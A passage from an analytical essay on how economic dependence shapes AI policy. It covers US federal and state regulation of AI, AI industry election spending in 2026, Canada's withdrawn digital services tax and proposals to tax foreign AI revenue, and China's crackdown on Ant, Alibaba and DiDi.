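AI also supports spending through the stock market. In October 2025, JPMorgan Chase analysts counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Knightley estimates that households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release and that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That gives roughly $500 billion in extra spending over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year. This probably overstates AI's effect because it attributes the entire rise to AI. But it would be too low if households spend the 1.5 cents every year they hold the wealth, which is how economists often use such figures.

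On the same assumption, an ordinary fall in share prices does little damage. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing a Financial Times report, says large technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their autumn results. At 1.5 cents for each dollar lost, households would cut their spending by about $13.5 billion, less than 0.05% of GDP. A crash that wiped out most of the gains since 2022 would be much more serious.

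The autumn results also showed how much the companies now depend on investors. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, after a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. If investors become nervous, a boom that needs new loans and share sales may end sooner than one funded from profits, whatever governments do.

California has more to lose than the country as a whole. Its personal income tax supplies well over half of the state's general fund, and the top 1% of earners usually pay between 40% and 50% of that tax. The state taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3%, so its revenue jumps when technology workers receive or sell valuable shares. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, reported that enthusiasm for AI was lifting income-tax receipts but warned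 that this might not last. The office still expected a deficit of nearly $18 billion. Californian officials also know that a crash can threaten their jobs, because the budget crisis after the dot-com bust helped lead voters to remove Governor Gray Davis in 2003.

### Federal restraint

The Trump administration has mostly tried to prevent regulation of the AI industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. After another attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

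An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes a national framework that would override state laws as still a central dispute at the November 2026 midterm elections.

The administration has also helped the industry in less visible ways. Axios reports that it largely shielded AI equipment from its broad tariffs, although such products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. This was a considerable concession for an administration so committed to tariffs, and dependence on AI investment is a plausible reason for it.

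On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Such an investigation can lead to penalties, so the federal government has not left the industry entirely alone. The investigation has so far cost the companies far less than the Pentagon's ban threatened to cost Anthropic.

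Officials have sometimes given economic dependence as their reason. In late November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited a newspaper report that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession and said the country couldn't afford to go backwards. His argument is close to Lindblom's mechanism. The newspaper's figure was higher than most estimates that subtract imports, but structural power depends on what officials believe. Sacks was also a technology investor who had long favoured light regulation, so he may have been using the statistic to defend a view he already held.

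### The argument over a federal backstop

Three weeks earlier, the same adviser had been much less accommodating about public money. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its data centres. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper. OpenAI had by then committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and it expected its annualised revenue to reach $20 billion by the end of the year.

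Friar withdrew the word within hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help in a letter to the White House on 27 October. It proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and servers, and suggested loans or loan guarantees for equipment manufacturers. Altman distinguished between a guarantee for his company's debts and support for American industry in general. This distinction has some merit, but if the government pays part of the cost of making servers, their largest buyers benefit too.

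Sacks's argument about replacement holds if only one developer fails. If OpenAI alone failed, its customers could move to a competitor and another company might buy its data centres. But investors could lose confidence in all five developers at once, and then having several competitors would offer no protection. In such a crisis, a government that had promised not to rescue anyone might change its mind, as governments have done before with companies they considered indispensable.

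Lenders can profit from this doubt before anything goes wrong. Suppose a loan of 100 has a 10% chance of default, and the lender would recover 40. The expected loss is 0.10 × 60 = 6. If the lender thinks there is an even chance that the government would step in and repay it, the expected loss falls to 3, and the borrower can get a lower interest rate. In general, with default probability $d$, loss $\ell$ and rescue probability $r$, the expected loss is

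$$d\,\ell\,(1 - r).$$

The government hasn't paid or promised anything, but the expectation of a rescue has made the loan cheaper. This may be why some politicians want to rule one out in advance. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressive members of the House introduced a resolution on 29 October 2026 against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. A resolution would not bind a later Congress, so lenders may not give it much weight.

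The backstop episode is some evidence against strong structural power, because the government publicly refused OpenAI, a company at the centre of the boom. But refusing was easy at the time. OpenAI wasn't about to fail, a bailout would have been unpopular, and private lenders were still willing to finance data centres.

### States that legislated anyway

California, Illinois and New York passed AI laws during the boom. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. These laws restrict particular uses and would hardly affect plans for data centres.

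California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

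New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state regulation. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Negotiations with Hochul reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban.

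New York passed a law despite federal pressure, but a much milder one than its legislators had wanted. A count of laws passed would not show that difference. Structural power may have most of its effect during drafting, when officials remove provisions that might drive investment away. The change in New York fits that explanation, but it fits ordinary lobbying and Hochul's stated wish to match California's rules equally well.

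Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, even though it is one of the main sites of the data-centre boom and has a business-friendly Republican government. A 2025 state law also requires large new electricity users to accept power cuts in an emergency. Such measures can delay construction directly, unlike a requirement to publish a safety plan. Texas may have acted more to prevent blackouts than to discipline AI companies, but the measures show that a state will delay AI investment when it threatens something voters value more.

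### What the election money bought

If companies influence policy mainly through instrumental power, their spending should matter more than the country's dependence on them. The AI industry made a serious attempt to gain influence through political spending in 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light national rules. Anthropic backed Public First, which supports stricter regulation. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

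Their largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where reported spending passed $29 million. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. The result may have frightened other legislators, but it is poor evidence that money decides such races, since the side that spent more lost.

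The industry then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the committees changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to his figures, reported by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Brockman also withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

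In November the Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that opposition to data centres influenced important races. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so the difference is weak evidence of which group spent its money better. The network did badly in competitive races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost. They included Senator Darline Graham, for whom committees linked to the network had spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count.

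White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. However, most of this money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main committee alone spent $166 million. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, and they might have lost whoever funded them.

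It is uncertain how many voters were thinking about AI. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, while HR NEWS cites polls from before the election in which AI ranked low among voters' priorities. The first figure is probably too high, because people readily agree that something matters when a pollster names it. Candidates evidently thought the subject was worth raising, since *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning Democrats in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres.

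The timing is also evidence that election money was not the original cause of federal restraint. The House passed its ban on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future existed. The companies were already lobbying, and their election money may since have discouraged some members of Congress from proposing strict rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told Wired that the spending was meant to intimidate. If she is right, the effect would be greatest among legislators who were never targeted, and it would not show up in election results.

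### China and ideology

Trump's officials also regularly argue that a patchwork of state laws would help China overtake the United States, and companies have encouraged this view. Someone who holds it would favour light regulation even if AI contributed nothing to current growth.

The administration's own conduct suggests that this explanation is incomplete. On 8 December 2025, three days before his order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was far better than the chips Nvidia had previously been able to sell there. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would probably not have allowed these sales. One can defend them as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but they certainly suited Nvidia.

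The timing favors ideology as the explanation for the administration's opposition to AI regulation. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Furman published his estimate eight months later. The administration therefore disliked regulation before the alarming growth figures appeared, though the figures may have made it more reluctant to change course.

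Party alone doesn't explain the pattern, because nearly every Republican senator voted in July 2025 to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Some cared about children's safety or about the rights of their own states, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, later opposed Trump's attempt to override those laws. The Senate vote is also hard to explain by structural power, because it came the day after a half-year in which, by Furman's calculation, technology accounted for nearly all growth. But senators didn't have that calculation yet, and striking out the ban imposed no new cost on any company.

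### California as the hard case

California has regulated AI despite relying on the industry more than most states do. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, even though the AI boom was stronger and the state's budget was more exposed to it.

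The second bill, SB 53, cost the companies much less. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the rules for large developers, and most frontier developers already published safety plans of some kind. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. A company that already does what a law requires loses little by supporting it, and may gain if competitors have to do the same. A law this mild also gives investors no reason to leave. SB 53 shows that dependence doesn't prevent all regulation, but not that California could pass a law its main companies would find expensive.

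Leaving California would do little to free a company from the state's regulations, because California can regulate what a business sells to its 39 million residents even if the headquarters are in Texas. Taxes on income and wealth are different, because the state loses most of the revenue when a rich resident leaves. Consistent with this, Newsom signed SB 53 but opposed a trade union's proposal for a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, arguing that it would drive them out of the state. California's dependence on the industry probably gives technology companies and their owners more influence over its taxes than over its safety rules.

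Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November 2026 with help from Public First. His career suggests that a politician can regulate AI in the industry's home state and still win higher office. But it also depended partly on money from an AI company, so the fight over regulation is hard to describe as one between the industry and the public.

### Causes that point the same way

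Structural power, lobbying, fear of China and dislike of regulation could each explain why Trump's government resisted strict AI laws, so the resistance alone doesn't show which mattered most. They also reinforce each other. A company can strengthen officials' fears by paying for advertisements about jobs and competition with China, and an official who dislikes regulation will find the highest estimate of AI's contribution to growth the most convincing.

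Comparing states doesn't solve the problem either, because there are so few of them and they differ in so many ways that almost any explanation can fit. California and New York have Democratic governments, large technology or financial industries and voters who favour regulation. Texas has different politics, and its investment is mostly in buildings and power supply.

The next two years may provide better evidence of what has held Congress back. Some Democrats, including Greg Casar, the leader of the House progressives, treat their victory as a mandate to act against large technology companies. If fear of campaign money was the main obstacle, November's defeats should make Congress bolder. If it was fear for the economy, members should still hesitate over any law that threatens investment, at least while the boom lasts. Trump can veto what they pass, so their votes will be more informative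 than the resulting laws.

If AI investment crashed, officials who had avoided regulating AI to protect that investment would have less to protect, because companies would have cancelled their projects. Block similarly argues that investors lose their veto over policy in a depression. Officials who feared China or disliked regulation on principle would have no reason to change their minds. The government would also have to decide whether to keep Sacks's November 2025 promise of no federal bailout for AI when several companies were in trouble at once and owed money to banks and pension funds.

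## Canada's withdrawn digital services tax

Lawmakers in California and New York can bargain with AI companies in their own country, but a foreign government that wants something from the same companies may also have to deal with Washington. On 29 June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies, most of them American, the night before the first payment was due. President Trump had ended trade talks over the tax two days earlier. It didn't cover AI subscriptions, but it closely resembles the taxes economists now suggest for countries that buy their AI from abroad.

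### What the tax covered

A company like Google can earn a lot from Canadian users and owe little Canadian income tax, because it records much of the profit in other countries. Canada chose to tax revenue instead, which is harder to move. The Government of Canada's *Digital Services Tax Act* (2024) imposed a 3% tax on revenue from online marketplaces, targeted advertising, social media and the sale of user data. It based users' locations on evidence such as billing and internet addresses, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers.

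Two thresholds in the Government of Canada's *Digital Services Tax Regulations* (2024) excluded smaller companies from the tax. It applied only if a company or its corporate group had worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than C$20 million of the taxed kinds of revenue in Canada. The first C$20 million of that Canadian revenue was exempt, so a company with C$520 million of it in a year would have owed 3% of C$500 million, or C$15 million.

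Parliament passed the tax in June 2024 but applied it to revenue from 2022 onwards, with the first payment due on 30 June 2025, according to *Understanding Canada's New Digital Services Tax*, a summary by the law firm Stikeman Elliott. That payment would have covered three years of tax, which gave the companies and the US government an obvious deadline.

The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates the cost of policies for Canada's parliament, had forecast that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, with almost C$2.5 billion in the first year and a little under C$1.2 billion in the last. The finance department later expected less. One of its officials told MPs that scrapping the tax would cost C$2.3 billion for 2024–25 and C$900 million in each later year, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

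### Four days in June

American opposition began well before Trump returned to office. Bloomberg Tax's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Projected to Raise C$7.2B by 2028* (2023) reported that the United States had repeatedly warned of trade retaliation, and in August 2024 Joe Biden's trade representative challenged the tax under the North American trade agreement. The companies had asked for this kind of help. Their trade association, CCIA (2024), warned in a study of the tax that other countries would copy Canada if the United States failed to "protest, investigate, or retaliate".

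On Friday 27 June 2025, Trump broke off the trade talks, calling the tax a "blatant attack" on American technology companies, as TechRepublic's *Canada Withdraws Digital Services to Restore US Trade Talks* (2025) reports. He also said he would announce a new tariff on Canada within a week. Late on Sunday, Canada's finance ministry said it would halt the collection due the next day and repeal the tax. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) says these steps were meant to support the negotiations, which the two leaders had agreed to resume, aiming for a deal by 21 July.

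The talks resumed, but the two countries did not reach a deal by that date. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. In October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement by the government of Ontario that used Ronald Reagan's criticism of tariffs. Perhaps Canada would have fared worse if it had kept the tax. But it had already dropped the tax to restart the talks, so it could no longer offer to do so in return for lower tariffs.

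The repeal became law nine months later, on 26 March 2026, through the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026). The Act treats the tax as repealed from 20 June 2024, the day Parliament enacted it, and requires the government to refund anything companies had paid, with interest.

### A billion dollars of tax against 565 billion of exports

The United States bought about US$413 billion of Canadian goods in 2024, or roughly C$565 billion at that year's exchange rate. The finance department's estimate of C$900 million a year in revenue from the tax is 0.16% of that. Trump wasn't threatening to stop all trade, so a fair comparison depends on how much of it Canada stood to lose.

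Let $X$ be the value of exports, $\delta$ the share of them that a new tariff would destroy, and $\lambda$ the net loss to Canada for each dollar of lost sales. This loss is less than a dollar because some workers and materials would find other uses. If keeping the tax raises the probability of the tariff by $q$, it is worth keeping only when its annual revenue $R$ satisfies

$$R > q\,\lambda\,\delta X.$$

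Suppose the tariff would destroy 5% of exports and each lost dollar of sales would cost Canada 20 cents. The loss would then be 0.2 × 0.05 × C$565 billion, or about C$5.7 billion a year. With $R$ at C$0.9 billion, Canada should drop the tax if keeping it raises the probability of the tariff by more than about 16 percentage points. In the first year, when C$2.3 billion is due, the threshold is about 40 points. The 5% and the 20 cents are guesses, but they would have to be large overestimates for keeping the tax to be a good risk over several years.

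Revenue also overstates what Canada would have gained, because Canadian advertisers were paying some of it. Google had been adding 2.5% to the price of advertisements shown in Canada since October 2024 to cover the tax.

The calculation assumes that giving in removes the danger, which the tariff increase a month later makes doubtful. Giving in may also encourage further demands. If $q$ was small, because Trump would have raised tariffs anyway, Canada gave up the revenue for very little. Ministers couldn't know this over a weekend, and wrongly keeping the tax would have been much more expensive than wrongly withdrawing it.

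A higher rate would not have made much difference. During the spring 2025 election campaign, the Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Increasing the digital services tax rate* (2025) estimated that a proposal to charge American companies 10% would raise an extra C$2.1 billion a year on average. That is under 0.4% of Canada's exports to the United States, and the higher rate would have given the US government a much better case that Canada was discriminating.

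### Why the companies needed their government

The technology companies had little leverage over Canada by themselves. If a company makes a profit of $25 on every $100 of Canadian revenue, it keeps $22 after the 3% tax but would give up all $25 by leaving the country. A threat to leave is therefore hard to believe, at least from a company with a margin well above 3%. Raising prices, as Google did, makes more sense.

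Meta had already tried a partial withdrawal from Canada. In August 2023, it stopped showing news on Facebook and Instagram there because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Two years later, the law was still in force. But news earned Meta little, and a complete withdrawal would have hurt both Canadians and the company more.

Trump could threaten industries that had nothing to do with digital services. In 2024, Canada's exports of goods to the United States were equivalent to about 18% of its GDP, while American exports of goods to Canada were equivalent to about 1.2% of American GDP. This is a particularly clear example of Hirschman's asymmetry. A carmaker in Ontario had no stake in how Canada taxed Google but would have lost sales in a trade war over the tax, so it had reason to want the tax gone.

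The threat was larger than the harm to American companies can explain. CCIA's highest estimate of lost export revenue was US$2.3 billion, less than 1% of US goods exports to Canada. Fear of imitation probably mattered more, since a tax that succeeded in Canada might have spread to much larger markets. A government also loses little by making a threat if the other side gives in before it has to act. The companies exercised instrumental power by lobbying Washington, but the leverage over Canada belonged to the American government.

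Britain has kept its digital services tax, a 2% levy introduced in 2020, despite similar pressure. CCIA puts the tax's revenue for 2025–26 at £944 million. The Trump administration agreed a trade deal with Britain in May 2025 that left the tax in place. The most likely reason is that Britain has less to lose from American tariffs. The United States takes about a sixth of Britain's goods exports, compared with three quarters of Canada's, and those British exports are worth around 2% of the country's GDP. Britain also sells a lot of services to the United States, but tariffs don't apply to those. It also helped that companies had been paying the British tax for years, while Canada was about to send out its first bill, which covered three years.

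India and Italy have moved in Canada's direction. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), India dropped its digital services tax and Italy agreed to reform its own, while France has wanted a higher rate and was warned of retaliation. The paper also reports that Britain's surviving tax has been described as a likely concession.

### When the income from AI goes abroad

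Canada's law covered four kinds of revenue, and subscriptions to AI models were not among them. This omission was small in 2024 but would become large if AI took over much of the work that now provides taxable wages and the companies selling the AI were foreign.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated such a country, using Britain as the main example. The model has 2,000 households and two kinds of production. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI works alongside people in office jobs. As automation spreads, AI takes over nearly all the office tasks, and the wages for them almost disappear. The foreign company that owns the AI charges a markup over its computing costs equal to a quarter of the value added in the office part of the economy. This markup, about 13% of national output, leaves the country each year as a licence fee.

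Corporate tax collects almost nothing from this income, because businesses can deduct the fee. Suppose a British firm has revenue of 100, pays 85 for wages, computing and everything else, and pays 13 as a licence fee. Its taxable profit is 2, and it owes 0.5 at Britain's 25% rate. Without the deduction, it would owe 3.75. A wealth tax on British residents wouldn't apply to the AI's owner, who lives elsewhere.

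The table gives Wossnig's results for an economy that has finished automating. The revenue includes corporate tax.

| Policy | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
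| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because a robot has to be where it works, but competition leaves little profit in owning one. Only the levy on AI revenue and the tax on outgoing fees reach the markup. Moving servers abroad doesn't change this, since both depend on sales to local customers or payments by them. But the levy is cruder than Wossnig's summary suggests. Collecting 3.7% of output at a rate of 10% requires a base of 37% of output, and the markup is only 13%, so most of the levy falls on ordinary income from AI production.

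The last column shows the foreign owner using untaxed income to buy up the country's companies. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the owner reinvests everything locally. If it instead spends everything on the country's goods, it ends up owning none of the capital, but output is about three quarters of what it would be with full reinvestment. Wossnig considers something in between realistic.

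The 13% is an assumption as well. Wossnig based the markup on research on companies with strong market power, and acknowledges that the leading AI developers were still losing money. According to the model, the markup could grow if one supplier became indispensable. It could also vanish if free open-weight models became just as good. Foreign ownership would then fall towards zero, and the government would have nothing to tax. I think it is safest to rely on the simulation's ranking of the taxes, which held when Wossnig varied the markup, and not on its percentages.

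The two taxes that work also have practical weaknesses. Tax treaties usually cap the rate on outgoing licence fees well below 30%, and a company can route its fees through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. When Wossnig made this routing easier for the owner, revenue from a combination of taxes fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

The simulation leaves out retaliation, although Wossnig discusses it afterwards. The effective taxes in the table are the ones most like the tax Canada abandoned, but the amounts would be very different. A tax that raised 4% of output would bring Canada about C$124 billion a year. Under the earlier assumption of 20 cents lost per dollar, losing all its goods exports to the United States would cost Canada C$113 billion, though the real cost of so large a shock would surely be higher. A country might then rationally refuse to back down. The United States would also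 have far more income to protect, and by then it might threaten to cut off access to the models as well as raise tariffs.

### A tax on AI use

The most detailed recent proposal, from three Oxford researchers, is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies use to calculate bills (Irwin, Wu and Barez 2026, in *Position*). The tax would be a percentage of the bill, so at a rate of 10%, the government of the country where the customer is located would receive 10 cents for a $1 bill. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, and AI companies below a certain revenue would be exempt.

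Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the number of tokens against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work reliably yet, but the tax may not need them. If it is a percentage of the price, an auditor can look at invoices, as with any sales tax, and the number of tokens matters only if the company is hiding sales.

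Limiting the tax to final consumers creates a larger problem. A bank that replaces its clerks with AI would pay nothing because it is a business customer, even though this is how the government loses wage taxes. Irwin and colleagues exempted businesses to avoid discouraging investment, which is a sensible rule for consumption taxes in general. But the exemption means the tax would raise much less than its rate suggests, unless households came to spend a great deal on AI directly.

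The usual first objection is relocation. Dave Friedman, one of the critics Wossnig discusses, argues that taxing domestic providers effectively subsidises foreign ones. This is a good argument against an American tax on American developers, whose customers could switch to a foreign model. It has less force when the tax is based on the customer's location, because a sale in Toronto is taxable wherever the seller and its servers are. Canada's law already had a workable test of where users are. The remaining gap is self-hosting, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does so without a sale that can be taxed. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, but that seems like too much surveillance for enforcing a sales tax.

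A second worry is competitiveness. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that high taxes drive inventive people and firms elsewhere, but reply that governments could exempt small companies and wait until AI profits are very large. For a country with no leading AI developer, the greater risk is that foreign suppliers will offer less there or charge more, not that a developer will leave. When Wossnig allowed suppliers to respond in this way, output eventually fell to around four fifths of its untaxed level, although the tax still raised money. The size of this loss depends on how suppliers are assumed to respond, but even a quarter of it would be a large loss.

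It is also hard to define what the tax applies to. A token is a poor unit because each company decides how to divide text into tokens, and because prices fall so fast. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $10. According to Friedman, prices have fallen about two-hundred-fold a year. At that rate, after a year the tokens would cost 5 cents and the same charge would be a 2,000% tax. Irwin and colleagues propose charging a percentage of the price, which avoids this but still requires deciding which products count as AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) raise the same problem for electricity, asking whether power used for a search engine is AI-related if the results later help to train a model. Similarly, a company that sells a word processor with an AI assistant could claim that customers are paying for the word processor.

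An ordinary sales tax doesn't need a definition of AI. Canada has charged its federal sales tax on foreign digital services since 2021, and the tax is harder to call discriminatory because it applies to Canadian sellers too. A general sales tax dependably raises money from residents' spending on AI, but customers pay most of it, so it takes little from the foreign owners unless they lower their prices to keep customers. A tax that targets those owners more precisely is more likely to draw objections from their government.

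Irwin and colleagues expect that objection and cite the disputes over digital services taxes as a precedent. They suggest that willing countries introduce the tax together, and point out that the European Union adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A group would have a stronger position than Canada had, because the United States would have to impose tariffs on many of its customers at once. But each member could get better terms by being the first to leave, and governments have so far mostly settled their digital tax disputes with Washington one at a time.

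## China and its technology companies since 2020

Canada gave up its digital services tax because the American government defended the companies that would have paid it. After 2020, China's technology companies had no government to defend them in this way, because their own was acting against them. In November 2020, Chinese officials stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. Over the next three years they fined Ant Group, Alibaba and DiDi about $5 billion in total. These companies served hundreds of millions of people, so their treatment is evidence against the idea that economic weight protects a company from its home state.

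### Ant, Alibaba and DiDi

Ant Group ran Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and arranged loans for its users. Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled the company. On 24 October 2020, when Ant was preparing to raise about $35 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Nine days later the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him to a joint meeting, as Fortune (2020) reported. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the Shanghai half of the sale. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the meeting and a change in financial regulation. Ant Group's *Suspension of the H Share Listing* (2020) announced the same day that the Hong Kong half would stop too.

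The regulators had a serious reason to worry about Ant. By mid-2020 its customers owed about 2.15 trillion yuan on loans it had arranged, but Ant carried only about 2% of this on its own books. Banks and other investors had put up the rest and would bear most of the losses. On the day of the meeting with Ma, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If that had applied to all of Ant's lending, its own share would have risen from

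$$0.02 \times 2{,}150 = 43 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.30 \times 2{,}150 = 645$$

billion yuan. This is an upper limit, because Ant had made some of the loans without a partner bank. Still, the authorities had cleared the share sale less than two weeks earlier, knowing how Ant lent, so Ma's speech probably affected the timing.

Investigators raided Alibaba next, on 24 December 2020, and the following April the market regulator fined it for forcing merchants to choose between its platform and its rivals'. According to China Justice Observer, the fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic revenue. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the maximum was 10% and that the American chip company Qualcomm once paid 8%. Alibaba may have got a lower rate because it cooperated or because officials didn't want to damage it badly. JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty*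 (2021) reports that the company had 60 days to appeal but accepted the decision the next day.

Alibaba's executives expected the antitrust fine to do no material harm to the business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, but the regulator also sent the company a letter of "guidance" with more far-reaching instructions. Three days after announcing the fine, the regulator summoned 34 of China's largest internet companies and gave them a month to correct their practices and publicly promise to obey the law.

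The ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after ignoring official warnings to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a security review, and it soon had DiDi's apps removed from Chinese app stores. The official account of the decision a year later, given by Webster (2022) in *Translation*, listed 16 violations, including collecting 107 million pieces of facial-recognition data and storing drivers' identity numbers unencrypted. An unnamed official said further violations affected national security and would therefore stay secret, so DiDi could hardly defend itself against them in public.

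| Company | Date of fine | Fine (billion yuan) | Share of annual revenue | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 2021 | 18.2 | 4% | End of exclusive deals with merchants |
| DiDi | July 2022 | 8.0 | more than 4% | Apps removed for about 18 months |
| Ant | July 2023 | 7.1 | no figure | Share sale cancelled, bank-style regulation |

China's internet regulator fined DiDi $1.2 billion, close to the 5% maximum under the country's privacy law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The regulator also fined DiDi's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each.

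The companies then changed their structure. In April 2021 regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma reduced his share of Ant's votes from just over half to about 6%. Alibaba announced in March 2023 that it would divide itself into six groups, most of which could raise money separately. Alibaba's plan is weaker evidence of official pressure, because investors also liked it and the company abandoned the listing of its cloud business, an important part of the plan, within eight months.

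### Why the companies complied

The fines were small for companies of this size. Officials had stronger means of pressure, including control over licences. A Chinese company needs permission to lend money, process payments or publish a video game, and officials can stop granting it. They approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, which hurt Tencent, the country's largest games company, without any finding that it had broken the law.

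The Communist Party is also present inside companies. The law obliges companies to support party organisations, and the party's own rules call for one wherever at least three party members work. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank in Liechtenstein, describes this more loosely as a legal requirement for party committees in major firms. In a private company the committee usually has no vote on the board, but it keeps officials informed and tells managers what officials want. State investors have gone further at some companies, buying 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, with a seat on the board, and 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

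Officials can also pressure companies through finance. The state owns the largest banks, and its securities regulator can block a company from selling shares at home and, since 2023, abroad. Officials can also stop individuals from leaving the country, often without charging them. This may matter more to a founder than any fine, since shareholders bear most of a fine.

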